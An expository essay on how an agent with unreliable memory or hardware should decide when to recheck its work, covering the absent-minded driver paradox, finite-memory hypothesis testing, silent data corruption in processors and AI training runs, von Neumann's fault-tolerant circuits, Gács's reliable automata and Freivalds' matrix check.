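Piccione and Rubinstein weren't convinced. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they see no good reason to forbid the driver from considering a change that would also apply later, since he knows that identical circumstances will come up again.

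The driver's second thoughts only partly answer this question. He applies the new $p$ at the next intersection, but his credence of 0.6 assumes that he followed the old $p$ at the last one. If the same reasoning determines what he does at both, he should compare values of $p$ over the whole trip, and $p=2/3$ is still the best. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the original plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

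### Have I been here before?

The 0.6 comes from counting intersections. The driver could instead count trips and split the probability of each trip equally among the intersections on it. On the best plan, a third of his trips include only the first intersection and two thirds include both, so his credence that he is at the first is $1/3+1/3=2/3$. With this credence, the plan fails Aumann, Hart and Perry's test, because continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting only 4/3.

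Piccione and Rubinstein have no firm view on which rule is right, but they show that counting trips can lose money. A coin toss decides whether an agent will face a choice once or twice, and the agent won't remember the first time if there is a second. An agent that counts trips gives each case a probability of one half, so it accepts a bet that wins $1.10 if it faces the choice once and loses $1 if it faces it twice. But if someone offers the bet every time, the agent either wins $1.10 or loses $2. An agent that counts occasions gives the single case a probability of one third and turns the bet down.

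Philosophers know this as the Sleeping Beauty problem, and call the two sides halvers and thirders. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe how a thirder can make good decisions by assuming that changing its present action leaves its other actions as they were, and a halver by assuming that the change applies on every occasion that looks the same. In either case, an agent that has adopted the best plan in advance has no reason to abandon it.

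### A forgetful checker

A paperclip agent that can't remember whether it has recounted is in the driver's position. Suppose its first recount adds $V$ to its payoff, later recounts add nothing, and every recount subtracts $k$. On each occasion it can recount or stop for good, and it can't tell the occasions apart.

If the agent doesn't flip a coin to decide whether to recount, it will either never recount or never stop. A rule that sounds sensible, such as "recount unless you remember having done so", will make it recount forever, however many resources each recount uses. Forgetting alone can therefore cause Bostrom's endless checking, even in an agent that cares about the resources it uses.

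Now let the agent recount with probability $c$ on each occasion. It recounts at least once with probability $c$, at least twice with probability $c^2$, and so on, so the average number of recounts is $c+c^2+c^3+\dots=c/(1-c)$. The plan is worth

$$W(c)=cV-\frac{c}{1-c}\,k$$

The slope of this function is $V-k/(1-c)^2$. As long as $V$ is greater than $k$, the best choice is

$$c=1-\sqrt{k/V}$$

The first recount of the million clips was worth about ten dollars and cost ten cents, so $V=100k$ and the best $c$ is 0.9. The agent then makes nine recounts on average, but one time in ten it makes none. This plan is worth $8.10. An agent that could remember whether it had recounted would do so once and come out $9.90 ahead. The $1.80 difference consists of a dollar lost through skipped recounts and 80 cents spent on eight unnecessary ones.

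Forgetting also makes a low price per recount much more dangerous. When an agent remembers its recounts, each thousandfold drop in price adds at most one more. The forgetful agent makes $\sqrt{V/k}-1$ recounts on average, so the first thousandfold drop raises its average from nine to about 315. At a billionth of a cent per recount, it makes about a million. Together they cost a thousandth of a cent, so this is still the agent's best available plan.

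As with the driver, second thoughts give the agent no reason to depart from its plan. It has ten occasions on average, recounting on nine and stopping on one, so only one occasion in ten is the first. It can therefore be 90% confident that it has already recounted. (If it divides each run equally among its occasions, as a halver might, the figure is about 74%.) Although this seems to favour stopping, recounting is just as good if the agent's later behaviour is fixed. A recount now has an expected benefit of one dollar, which is a tenth of ten dollars. It also leads to nine more recounts on average, which brings the total cost to one dollar.

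If the agent instead resets $c$ for both the current decision and later ones whenever it has this thought, the only value it won't change is $1-(k/V)^{1/3}$, or about 0.78. It will then skip the recount more than one time in five, and the plan is worth about $7.48. Such an agent does better if it fixes $c$ in advance and ignores how likely it is to have checked already.

### How hard is it to find the best plan?

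Finding the forgetful checker's best plan takes only a line of calculus, but most problems with forgetting are harder. Tewolde and colleagues use the fact that the value of a plan is always a polynomial in the probabilities the agent chooses, as $4p-3p^2$ is for the driver. They also show that any polynomial can be turned into a decision problem for a forgetful agent. Since maximising polynomials is NP-hard in general, finding the best plan is too, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody has found one. This remains true even if all the agent's decisions look alike to it and no run involves more than three steps. If the agent has perfect recall, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time.

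Researchers have since looked for practical ways around this. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) applies a technique that proves a limit on a polynomial by writing the gap as a sum of squares. For the driver,

$$\tfrac{4}{3}-(4p-3p^2)=3\left(p-\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2$$

A square is never negative, so no plan is worth more than 4/3, and only $p=2/3$ is worth that much.

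*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces 61 test problems, including two types in which the agent forgets by design. In one, the agent searches a network for people who belong to hidden groups, such as suitable blood donors. For privacy, it remembers only the people who turn out to be suitable, so it can waste a turn by looking at an unsuitable person again. In the other, testers run the agent in simulations that it can't tell from the real world, and it must not remember earlier tests.

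A commercial solver that guarantees the best plan finished only 28% of the problems, all of them small, even with at least four hours per problem. The other methods looked for a plan that the agent couldn't improve by changing its action on a single occasion. Regret matching, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far, generally performed best. One version matched the best value found by any method in about 70% of the problems, compared with 44% for ordinary gradient descent.

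Another gradient method, AMSGrad, converged more often than regret matching, but it had the advantage of being tried with 27 settings for each problem, and it matched the best value less often. Nobody knows how far these plans are from the best one in the larger problems. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed an example in which both gradient descent and regret matching end up with an arbitrarily bad plan.

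The hardness results concern the worst cases, which an agent with one pile to count won't meet. But an agent that forgets many things during a complicated job may be unable to work out how often to check each part.

### How much can a small memory learn?

The forgetful checker keeps no record, but real agents usually keep something, even if they can't store every result. In *Learning with Finite Memory*, Hellman and Cover (1970) worked out how well an agent can do when its memory has only $m$ possible states.

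The agent has to decide which of two hypotheses is true, and can run as many independent tests as it likes. It remembers only which of $m$ memory states it is in, and updates that state after each test by a fixed rule, which may involve chance. If its memory were unlimited, it could tally the results, and its chance of error would approach zero. But with $m$ states, its chance of error can't fall below a certain level above zero, whatever rule it uses and however many tests it runs.

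The floor depends on how strong the evidence can be. The likelihood ratio of a test result is its probability if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Let $g$ be the largest possible likelihood ratio divided by the smallest, and let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the prior probabilities of the two hypotheses. Unless one hypothesis starts out so probable that the tests can't compete with it, the floor is

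$$P^*=\frac{2\sqrt{\pi_0\pi_1\,g^{m-1}}-1}{g^{m-1}-1}$$

If the hypotheses are equally likely, the square root in the numerator is half of $g^{(m-1)/2}$, and the formula simplifies to

$$P^*=\frac{1}{1+g^{(m-1)/2}}$$

Suppose the agent wants to know whether a crate holds paperclips or staples, thinks the two equally likely, and has a test that is right 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 9 for a "clips" result and 1/9 for a "staples" result, so $g=81$. With two memory states the error floor is 10%, the same as the error rate from believing the latest test. With three states it is about 1.2%, and each further state divides it by about nine.

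*Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023), a survey, explains how Hellman and Cover's machine gets close to the floor. With three states, it can be in "clips", "unsure" or "staples". From "unsure", it moves to whichever answer the test gives. Once it has an answer, it is stubborn, and a contrary result moves it back to "unsure" only with a small probability $\delta$. If the crate holds clips, then in the long run moves in each direction between neighbouring states must balance:

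$$0.9\,s_{\text{unsure}}=0.1\,\delta\,s_{\text{clips}},\qquad 0.1\,s_{\text{unsure}}=0.9\,\delta\,s_{\text{staples}}$$

where $s$ is the share of time that the machine spends in each state. Dividing one equation by the other shows that it spends 81 times as long in "clips" as in "staples". As $\delta$ gets smaller, it spends almost no time in "unsure", so it is wrong about one time in 82. Without the stubbornness, when $\delta=1$, it would be wrong about 6% of the time.

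This accuracy takes many tests. At $\delta=0.01$, a machine that has settled on the wrong answer needs about 111 tests on average to leave it. It also has to keep testing forever, because if it stopped at its first answer, it would be wrong 10% of the time. With two more states, it could stop after only 2.4 tests on average, with the same one-in-82 chance of error. It would keep track of which answer is ahead and halt when one leads by two results. This needs three states for the running score and two for the final answers.

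The stubborn machine needs randomness, as the driver does. Hellman and Cover (1971) show in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* that for any fixed number of memory states, there are problems on which every deterministic machine with that many states does hardly better than guessing, while a randomized machine with two states is almost always right.

The error floor applies to rules that stay the same over time. Cover had also described a four-state machine whose error approaches zero, but its rule changes over time, so it needs a clock that can count without limit, which itself takes a large memory. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) extends the result to data that an adversary controls within limits. In that setting, a machine with one extra state can guarantee an error at least as low as the best that any machine could guarantee without that state.

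Memory size is rarely the problem for a computer. Three bits give eight states, which lowers the floor in the example to about one in 4.8 million. But Hellman and Cover assume that the machine never loses or misreads its state, and an embedded agent can't assume this.

### Writing it down

Descartes's other remedy for a weak memory was writing. In Rule XVI, he calls it a "happy invention" and recommends leaving nothing to memory that one could put on paper, in symbols as short as possible. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that their driver can't use writing or any other external device to keep track. If he could mark the dashboard at the first intersection, he would get home every time.

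A simple tally is enough to prevent absentmindedness. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) considers games in which all the players know how many moves have been made, and points out that such players can never confuse an earlier decision with a later one, though they may still forget other things. The paperclip agent should log both the recount and its result, because if it logs only the recount, it will know that it has checked but not what it found.

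For the forgetful checker, a tick in the log that means "recounted" raises the value of the plan from $8.10 to $9.90. The log needn't be very reliable. Suppose that with probability $e$ it shows a tick before the agent has recounted, so the agent stops without checking. The plan is then worth $(1-e)\times 9.90$ dollars, which is still more than the coin's $8.10 as long as $e$ is below about 18%.

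Lost ticks do far less damage. If the log fails to keep a tick with probability $f$, the agent recounts until one stays, which takes $1/(1-f)$ recounts on average. The log would have to lose about 95% of its ticks before the agent did better with the coin. The agent should therefore tick the log after the recount, not before. If the power then fails between the two steps, the agent wastes ten cents on a second recount, whereas if it had ticked first, it would skip a recount worth $9.90 after expenses.

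The agent also has to trust the log, which it can't fully do if its environment can rewrite its memory, as in Orseau and Ring's models. If it recounts the clips whenever it doubts the log, the log no longer helps it stop. It can do better by keeping a second copy elsewhere, since comparing two entries takes much less work than counting a million clips.

Ordinary hardware faults can also change an entry after the agent has written it. Engineers protect stored data with codes that detect or repair such damage, but these codes can't help if the processor miscounted and wrote the wrong number to the log.

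## How often do computers miscalculate without noticing?

When a processor fails, the computer usually crashes or reports an error. Sometimes it continues with a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. A paperclip agent with a faulty processor could finish its count normally and log the wrong total.

In 2021, Meta described a machine that sometimes computed a size of zero for files that weren't empty. Meta's software unpacks a compressed file only if its size is above zero, so it skipped these files and a database lost their contents. According to Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale*, the failures looked random while the program ran several tasks at once. When engineers ran one task at a time, the same inputs failed every time on the same core (a part of a processor that can run a program by itself). Core 59 always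 gave 0 as the whole-number part of $1.1^{53}$, which should be 156, but correctly gave 142 for $1.1^{52}$.

### Brief upsets and lasting defects

A particle from cosmic radiation can disturb a calculation, or flip a stored 0 to a 1, without damaging the chip. Engineers call this a transient fault. Other faults come from lasting defects in the chip. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) lists three sources: manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, weak spots that fail early in a chip's life, and wear. Some defects leave a point in the circuit permanently stuck at 0 or 1. Others slow a signal slightly, so that it arrives too late only at certain voltages or temperatures, and the errors come and go even though the defect is always there.

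If the agent counts its clips twice on the same chip, a particle is very unlikely to disturb both counts in the same way, so the totals will differ and expose the error. They may still agree if the particle flipped a bit in stored data that both counts use. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) relies on this by running part of a calculation twice and treating any mismatch as a fault. But a lasting defect can affect both runs identically, as with Core 59, which would have given 0 for $1.1^{53}$ every time.

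A correct answer today also doesn't show that the chip will give one tomorrow. Dixit, Boyle and colleagues (2022) report in *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* that engineers at Meta ran the same sequence of calculations on one device every day, and it failed only after six months.

### Faulty chips in the field

Big data centres have enough processors to show how common lasting defects are. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) describes cores at Google that had passed their manufacturing tests but sometimes miscalculated. Google noticed these "mercurial" cores through the disruption they caused across its fleet, and gave a rough count of a few per several thousand machines. One of them encrypted data incorrectly. Decrypting that data on any other core produced gibberish, but decrypting it on the same core returned the original text, so a check on that core would have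 found nothing wrong.

Dixit and colleagues estimate that about one device in a thousand at Meta miscalculates without detecting the error, based on around three years of testing. Meta tests its machines by giving them calculations with known answers and comparing the results. Some tests run for minutes while a machine is out of service for maintenance, and others run for milliseconds alongside its normal work. Data Center Knowledge's *Engineers at Meta Reveal How They Mitigate Hidden CPU Defects at Scale* reports that the short tests would find 70% of the corruptions within 15 days, but only the longer tests would find the rest.

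Meta (2025) contrasts its figure with a rate of one fault per million devices for particle strikes. This suggests that lasting defects are now the bigger problem, but the thousandfold difference is only a rough guide, because the lower figure is a modelling assumption from older studies and neither figure covers a stated period of time. Without that period, the agent can't use the particle-strike rate to estimate how likely a particle is to hit its chip during a one-minute count.

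The most detailed field study is *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which tested more than a million processors at Alibaba Cloud over 32 months, using 633 test programs from the chips' manufacturer. It found that 3.61 in every 10,000 were faulty, about one in 2,800, and the manufacturer confirmed each case. About 90% of these failed a test before they went into service. The other 0.348 per 10,000, about one in 29,000, passed those tests and failed later. The rate varied more than a hundredfold between chip designs, from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000, and newer designs weren't reliably better.

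These rates include only detected faults. Wang and colleagues also found faulty processors that the test programs missed, and some defects are hard to trigger. One processor failed a particular test only above 59°C, which was within its normal range, and several days of testing below that temperature produced no errors. Another had a core that failed only when neighbouring cores were busy, because they heated it. An agent that rechecks a result when the machine is idle and cool could therefore miss a fault that affected the original calculation.

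In the same study, errors in a given test on a given processor tended to change the same bits each time. Errors in calculations with fractions were usually small. With 64-bit numbers, 99.9% of them changed the result by less than 0.02%. If the agent estimated its total by weighing the pile, such an error would put it off by fewer than 200 clips in a million. The total would look plausible, but the agent could miss a target of exactly one million. Errors in whole numbers could be much larger. With 32-bit integers, about 40% of them were bigger than the correct value, so the agent might notice such an error without a recount.

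### Corruption in AI training

AI companies train their largest models on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks, so even rare faults matter. Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. In one 54-day period, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). Tyagi and colleagues report that Meta attributed six of these stops (1.4%) to silent data corruption, an average of one every nine days.

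The GPUs ran for a combined total of about 2,400 years, which is one known incident per 400 years of running a single GPU. The true rate of corruption was probably higher, because the six cases include only corruption that stopped the training and that engineers identified.

Google's Gemini team gave a similar figure in 2023: one event every week or two. Xia and colleagues describe this as an estimate, though some later papers present it as a count of actual disruptions. Google set up its training so that engineers could replay a step exactly, and a different result would point to a hardware error. But according to the reference page *Silent data corruption*, Google didn't say exactly how it detected corruption, or whether it caught small errors as well as large ones. Without those details and the number of chips involved, the figure can't be converted into a rate per chip.

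Only a few researchers have been able to study training on chips that were already faulty. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared healthy machines with faulty ones found in production. According to Tyagi and colleagues, the experiments covered 30 machines and 4,500 training steps. The faults changed the models' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and steered some models towards different solutions. When Ma and colleagues further trained existing models on the faulty machines, the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts, jumped suddenly in some runs.

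Most other recent studies inject faults deliberately, so they can show what an error does but not how often errors occur in the field.

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated the circuits of a data-centre GPU and fixed individual points in them at 0 or 1. They ran 63 small test programs, using over three million hours of simulation. In about 25,000 cases the output was silently wrong, and in about 28,000 the GPU hung or reported an error. About half of the corrupted values were zero. Only 1.01% were infinite or "not a number", the special values that training software often uses as warning signs. Software that checks only for these would therefore miss almost all of the corruption.

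Tyagi and colleagues simulated faults in the design of an Nvidia H100 GPU and recorded more than 6,000 error patterns. They injected such patterns into 7,664 training runs, with at most one faulty component per run. Training usually withstood infrequent faults. But in some parts of the calculation, and with some number formats, even a moderate rate of faults made training fail completely.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected intermittent faults while training models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU. In their first experiment, they flipped one bit at a time in a tenth of the training steps. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its scale, had a measurable effect. Faults did the most damage while the software was calculating how to adjust the parameters. They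 also found that detecting a suspicious update and repeating the step limited the damage. Repeating the step suits intermittent faults like these, but a permanently faulty circuit could corrupt the repeated step too.

Xia and colleagues injected brief faults, each affecting a single calculation. In models of about 130 million parameters, they corrupted 100,000 values in 1% of the training steps. Faults in the values that determine which earlier words a model attends to barely changed the loss at first, but they left some of the largest differences at the end of training. Xia and colleagues therefore calculate these values twice. With this and two safeguards that need less computation, two larger models trained almost as if there had been no faults, and training took 1.65% to 6.76% longer.

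Language model training can tolerate many small errors because later steps may correct them. Counting is less tolerant, since one wrong addition makes the total wrong unless another error happens to cancel it.

### What error-correcting memory misses

Computers protect stored data better than they protect calculations. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits calculated from the contents of each block of data. The most common kind can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Altenbernd and colleagues note that three or more flips can go undetected. Error-correcting memory also doesn't cover errors that happen during a calculation or on unprotected connections between components.

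*Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025) compares the parts of a processor. Caches, the small memories that hold data close at hand, usually have some protection. A fault in the logic that directs a program is likely to crash the program, so the failure is rarely silent. The arithmetic units have little or no protection, because checking every result would slow them down, and a fault in them can change a number while the program keeps running normally. The units that handle fractions or process many numbers at once are the most likely to cause silent errors.

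Storage can still corrupt data. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites a six-month test at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, in which 128 megabytes out of about 97 petabytes became permanently corrupted, or about one byte in 800 million. If the agent's log were on similar hardware, an eight-byte entry would have at most about a 1 in 100 million chance of damage. The same source describes a 41-month study of 1.53 million disk drives by the storage company NetApp, which found over 400,000 cases in which data no longer matched its checksum, a short code calculated from the data. The disk controllers missed 30,000 of these, and only a routine scan that reread the disks found them.

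A faulty processor can miscalculate a checksum. One processor at Alibaba did this intermittently, which made good data look corrupt, and engineers spent weeks finding the cause.

### From a fleet to a single count

Most faulty processors get most calculations right, and a job may never use the faulty part, so one faulty processor in a thousand doesn't mean one wrong answer in a thousand. Chatzopoulos and colleagues point out that there is no public data on how often programs in large fleets produce silently wrong results. They combined simulated faults with Meta's field data to compare processor designs. The simulated faults were permanent, while many real defects come and go, so the results are a pessimistic upper limit.

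An agent can still make a rough estimate for a job on one processor:

$$P(\text{wrong})\approx f\,u\,\bigl(1-e^{-rt}\bigr)\,m$$

Here $f$ is the chance that the processor has an undetected lasting defect, and $u$ is the chance that the job would trigger it. While the job is triggering the defect, errors occur at random at an average rate of $r$ per minute. The job takes $t$ minutes, and $m$ is the chance that the errors change the final answer.

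The Alibaba study gives plausible values for most of these:

- For $f$, take 0.348 in 10,000, the share of processors that passed the early tests and failed later. This is too high if many of them became faulty only partway through the study, and too low if the tests missed many others.
- For $u$, take 4%. Of the ten faulty processors that Wang and colleagues describe individually, the worst failed 25 of the 633 tests. This treats the agent's count as if it were one of those tests, picked at random.
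- For $r$, take one error per minute. On the faulty processors, the rate in the tests they failed ranged from 0.01 to hundreds per minute, and about half of these rates were above one.

If the count takes one minute and any error spoils it, then

$$P(\text{wrong})\approx 0.0000348\times 0.04\times 0.63\times 1\approx 9\times 10^{-7}$$

or a little under one in a million. The figure is uncertain, mostly because of $u$. Wang and colleagues found that the tests that failed used the faulty instruction several orders of magnitude more often than other tests did, so the risk may be much lower if the count seldom uses it. But it could be higher if the count happens to depend on the operation that a common defect affects. For a job on one processor, the risk from lasting defects can't exceed $f$, since the other factors are all at most 1.

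If a correct pile is worth 10,000 dollars, a one-in-a-million risk of a processor error costs the agent about one cent on average, so it wouldn't pay ten cents for a recount to guard against that risk alone. The total risk was about a thousand times as large in the earlier example, where each clip had a one-in-a-billion chance of a slip. If those slip rates are realistic, the agent has much more reason to worry about its camera and counting program than its arithmetic unit.

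A job that runs on thousands of chips is more likely to include a faulty one. If one GPU in a thousand were faulty, a cluster of 16,384 would contain about 16 faulty ones, and the chance of having none would be less than one in ten million. A bad value from one chip can spread to all the others when they combine their results. An agent running on such a cluster would have good reason to check its work even if each chip were very unlikely to fail, and it could use remedies such as voting between machines or coded arithmetic.

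The errors behind this average would also be concentrated in a few processors, which would get the count wrong repeatedly while nearly all the others got it right every time. Suppose a trusted count on another machine shows that the agent's own processor got the total wrong, and the agent can rule out a particle strike and a software bug. The agent then knows that the processor is faulty and that this job triggers the fault, so $f$ and $u$ are both close to 1. On the same assumptions, the chance that its next count on that processor will be wrong rises from about one in a million to 63%.

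## How reliable can a machine with unreliable parts become?

The simplest protection against a faulty processor is to run a calculation on three processors and go with the majority. Suppose each copy gives a wrong yes-or-no answer with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the device that takes the vote never fails. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies fail, which has probability $3p^2(1-p)$, or if all three fail, which has probability $p^3$. The total is

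$$3p^2-2p^3$$

If each copy fails one time in 1,000, a majority vote of three copies fails about three times in a million. With five copies it fails about once in 100 million, and with seven about once in 30 billion.

### When the voters fail too

A real voting device contains the same kinds of parts as the copies. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures from 1952 that appeared in print in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann let every part fail with the same probability $\varepsilon$, including the voters. If each of a voter's three inputs is wrong with probability $\eta$, its output is wrong with probability

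$$\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2-2\eta^3)$$

If $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are both 1 in 1,000, this comes to about 1.003 in 1,000. A single vote gains nothing here because its answer can't be more reliable than the part that produces it.

Voting helps in long calculations, where errors would otherwise build up. Von Neumann's example is a memory cell that sends a bit round a loop and reverses it with probability $\varepsilon$ on each pass. After $s$ passes, the bit is right with probability

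$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-2\varepsilon)^s$$

At one reversal in 1,000, the chance that the bit is still correct falls to about 50.1% after 3,000 passes, so the bit has lost almost all its information. Repeated voting can stop this decay. If each vote compares three independent copies of everything that came before it, the chance of error settles at about 1.003 in 1,000. This works only if $\varepsilon$, the chance that a voter reverses its output, is below one sixth. Above that, the voters add more errors than they remove, and the chance that the output is correct drifts towards 50%.

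The parts also have to calculate, and calculations are harder to protect from errors. A vote can tolerate one wrong input because its inputs should all be the same, but the inputs to a calculation usually differ, and an error in any of them can spoil the result. Von Neumann alternated calculation with voting and showed that the chance of error stays bounded if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.73%. But each further step triples the number of parts, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about $2\times10^{76}$ parts.

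### Bundles of wires

Von Neumann's second design needs far fewer parts. It replaces each wire with a bundle of $N$ wires that carry the same message. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the bundle means "yes", and if at most 7% are on, it means "no". Anything in between counts as a failure. The answer is spread over many wires, so its reliability no longer depends on one final part. But if a single switch has to act on the answer, the reliability of that switch is again the limit.

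Each gate becomes $N$ gates, and each of these takes one wire from every incoming bundle. Errors in the bundles can add up, so two bundles that each have 4% of their wires wrong may produce one with 8% wrong. The machine therefore follows each operation with a restoring stage. In the version easiest to describe, this stage shuffles the wires and takes majority votes among groups of three. If a share $\alpha$ of the wires is wrong before this stage, the share afterwards is about $3\alpha^2-2\alpha^3$, plus any errors the voters add. With perfect voters, one round reduces 10% to 2.8%, and a second reduces that to 0.23%. Without the shuffling, wrong wires could keep landing in the same groups and outvoting the right ones.

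A bundle fails only if many of its wires go wrong together, and the chance of this falls roughly exponentially as $N$ grows. Von Neumann worked out the figures for a machine made of one kind of two-input gate, now called NAND. It works if each gate fails less than about 1.07% of the time. At a failure rate of 0.5%, his formula gives:

| Wires per bundle | Chance that one operation fails |
|---|---|
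| 1,000 | 3 in 100 |
| 5,000 | 6 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 billion |
| 20,000 | 1 in $10^{18}$ |

Suppose a calculation has $m$ operations and must fail with probability at most $\delta$. Each operation can then fail with probability at most $\delta/m$, so $N$ only has to grow in proportion to $\log(m/\delta)$. According to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023), von Neumann argued for this logarithmic factor, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved it.

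The factor is modest for large calculations, but the constant in front of it was very large. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need 14,000 wires in each bundle to run for eight hours between errors. He considered this impractical with the technology of the time. Making bundles of that size a quarter larger, though, would make errors roughly a thousand times rarer.

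### Is the extra hardware necessary?

In 1977, Dobrushin and Ortyukov claimed that some calculations can't avoid the logarithmic factor. Their example was parity, which asks whether an odd or even number of the inputs are 1. In *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* (1991), Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis found two questionable steps in their proof and replaced it with a sound one.

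Both proofs treat part of each gate's failure rate as faults on its incoming wires. Suppose a circuit reads each of $n$ inputs over $m$ wires, and each wire reverses its signal with probability $\delta_w$. All $m$ copies of an input are wrong with probability $\delta_w^m$, and the rest of the circuit cannot detect the mistake. If this happens to an odd number of inputs, the circuit receives evidence for the wrong parity. For a million inputs and a 1% fault rate per wire, three wires per input leave at least a 43% chance of a wrong answer. With four, this lower limit falls to about 1%. Because $m$ has to grow with $\log n$, the circuit needs at least on the order of $n\log n$ wires and gates. Without faults, the number of gates would grow only in proportion to $n$.

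This result applies to counting, because the last binary digit of a count is the parity of the things counted. A circuit that examines a million items and reports exactly how many are paperclips therefore computes a parity, so it also needs the extra logarithmic factor. By contrast, Pippenger (1985), in *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, showed that for "almost all" yes-or-no functions, in a certain sense, unreliable gates increase circuit size by at most a constant factor.

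Later work settled how unreliable the parts can be in some designs. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, report that von Neumann's one sixth is the exact limit for three-input gates if the circuit uses each gate's output only once. For circuits that reuse outputs, they cite a proof that reliable computation is impossible above about 21%, which leaves the range between one sixth and 21% unresolved. Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, showed that the exact limit for two-input NAND gates, also without reuse, is about 8.86%. Below these exact limits, a machine can keep its answers better than a coin toss by a fixed margin, however long the calculation, but high reliability requires better parts or a bundled output.

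### Keeping a result forever

An agent may also need to keep its answer after calculating it. The computer scientist Péter Gács studied this problem with cellular automata. Each cell in a cellular automaton updates its state by the same rule, using its own state and those of its neighbours. In a noisy automaton, every update has a small chance of putting the cell in any other state.

A finite noisy automaton always loses its stored information eventually, because at some point enough cells will fail together. The positive rates conjecture was that even an infinitely long row of cells would lose its information. If faults turn a long stretch of 0s into 1s, the cells at the edge of the stretch have 0s on one side and 1s on the other, which doesn't show which side is wrong. Researchers have proved that rows using a majority vote among neighbours still lose their information.

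In *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, Gács builds a row of unreliable cells that stores information reliably. The cells form blocks, and each block acts as one cell of a second automaton. Those cells form larger blocks, which act as the cells of a third automaton, and so on. A block can repair an isolated fault, so it fails only when about two faults occur close together. If cells fail with probability $\varepsilon$ at one level, they fail with probability roughly $\varepsilon^2$ at the next. Ignoring constant factors, a failure probability of one in a thousand becomes one in a million and then one in a trillion. The blocks exist only as patterns in the cells' states, so faults damage them too, and the row has to keep rebuilding them.

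The result depends on several assumptions:

- The fault rate has to be below some small level. (*Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (2024) says that the automaton withstands any amount of noise, which overstates the theorem.)
- The row has to be infinite to remember forever. A finite row can only remember for longer as it gets bigger.
- Faults have to be transient, so that they change a cell's state but never the rule it follows. A processor core with a lasting defect breaks this assumption.
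- The rule has to discard information about past errors, which produces heat. *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (2021) states in its title what happens to automata that discard nothing.

The automaton is also so large and complicated that the 2024 work simulated only part of it. The automaton shows that reliable memory is possible in principle, but it is not a practical design for an agent's logbook.

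Gács says it isn't enough to run two computers and compare their results from time to time, because both will probably have made errors between comparisons. Suppose the paperclip agent counts a trillion clips, with the same one-in-a-billion chance of a slip at each clip. Every count will contain about 1,000 slips, so three separate counts will almost certainly give three different totals, and a vote at the end will be useless. If three counters instead vote after every thousand clips and all continue from the majority figure, the chance that two of them slip in the same thousand is about 3 in a trillion. Over the billion votes, the chance that this ever happens is about 0.3%. An agent making a long count should therefore check while it counts and not only afterwards.

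Stored information also needs upkeep for as long as anyone relies on it. An agent that wanted a permanent record of its million clips would have to keep checking and repairing that record forever, even if it never recounted the clips. The daily work could be small.

### Checks that cost less than a rerun

Voting requires the machine to do the whole job several times, but some answers are much easier to test than to calculate. The product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers, is a good example. The ordinary method of multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, found a much quicker way to test whether a claimed product $C$ of the matrices $A$ and $B$ is right:

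1. Choose a column $r$ of random 0s and 1s, with a fair coin toss for each entry.
2. Multiply $B$ by $r$, then multiply $A$ by the result, which gives $A(Br)$.
3. Multiply $C$ by $r$.
4. If $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ differ, reject $C$. If they match, toss new coins and repeat.

For a small example, take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

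The last entry of $C$ should be 50. If both coins give 1, then $A(Br)$ is $(41, 93)$ and $Cr$ is $(41, 94)$, so the test finds the error. If the second coin gives 0, which happens half the time, the test doesn't use the second column of $C$ and misses the error.

A wrong product passes each round with probability at most one half. To see why, let $D=AB-C$. If $C$ is wrong, $D has some nonzero entry $d_{ij}$. Entry $i$ of $Dr$ is $d_{ij}r_j$ plus terms that don't involve $r_j$. Once the other coin flips are fixed, at most one of the two equally likely values of $r_j$ makes this sum zero. The chance of missing the error in all $k$ rounds is therefore at most $2^{-k}$, which is about one in a million for 20 rounds and about one in $10^{30}$ for 100.

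Each round takes about three million multiplications for the large tables, so 20 rounds take 6% of the work of a rerun, and 100 rounds take 30%. If the test itself runs correctly, it never rejects a right answer, so it avoids a recount's risk $s$ of spoiling a correct result.

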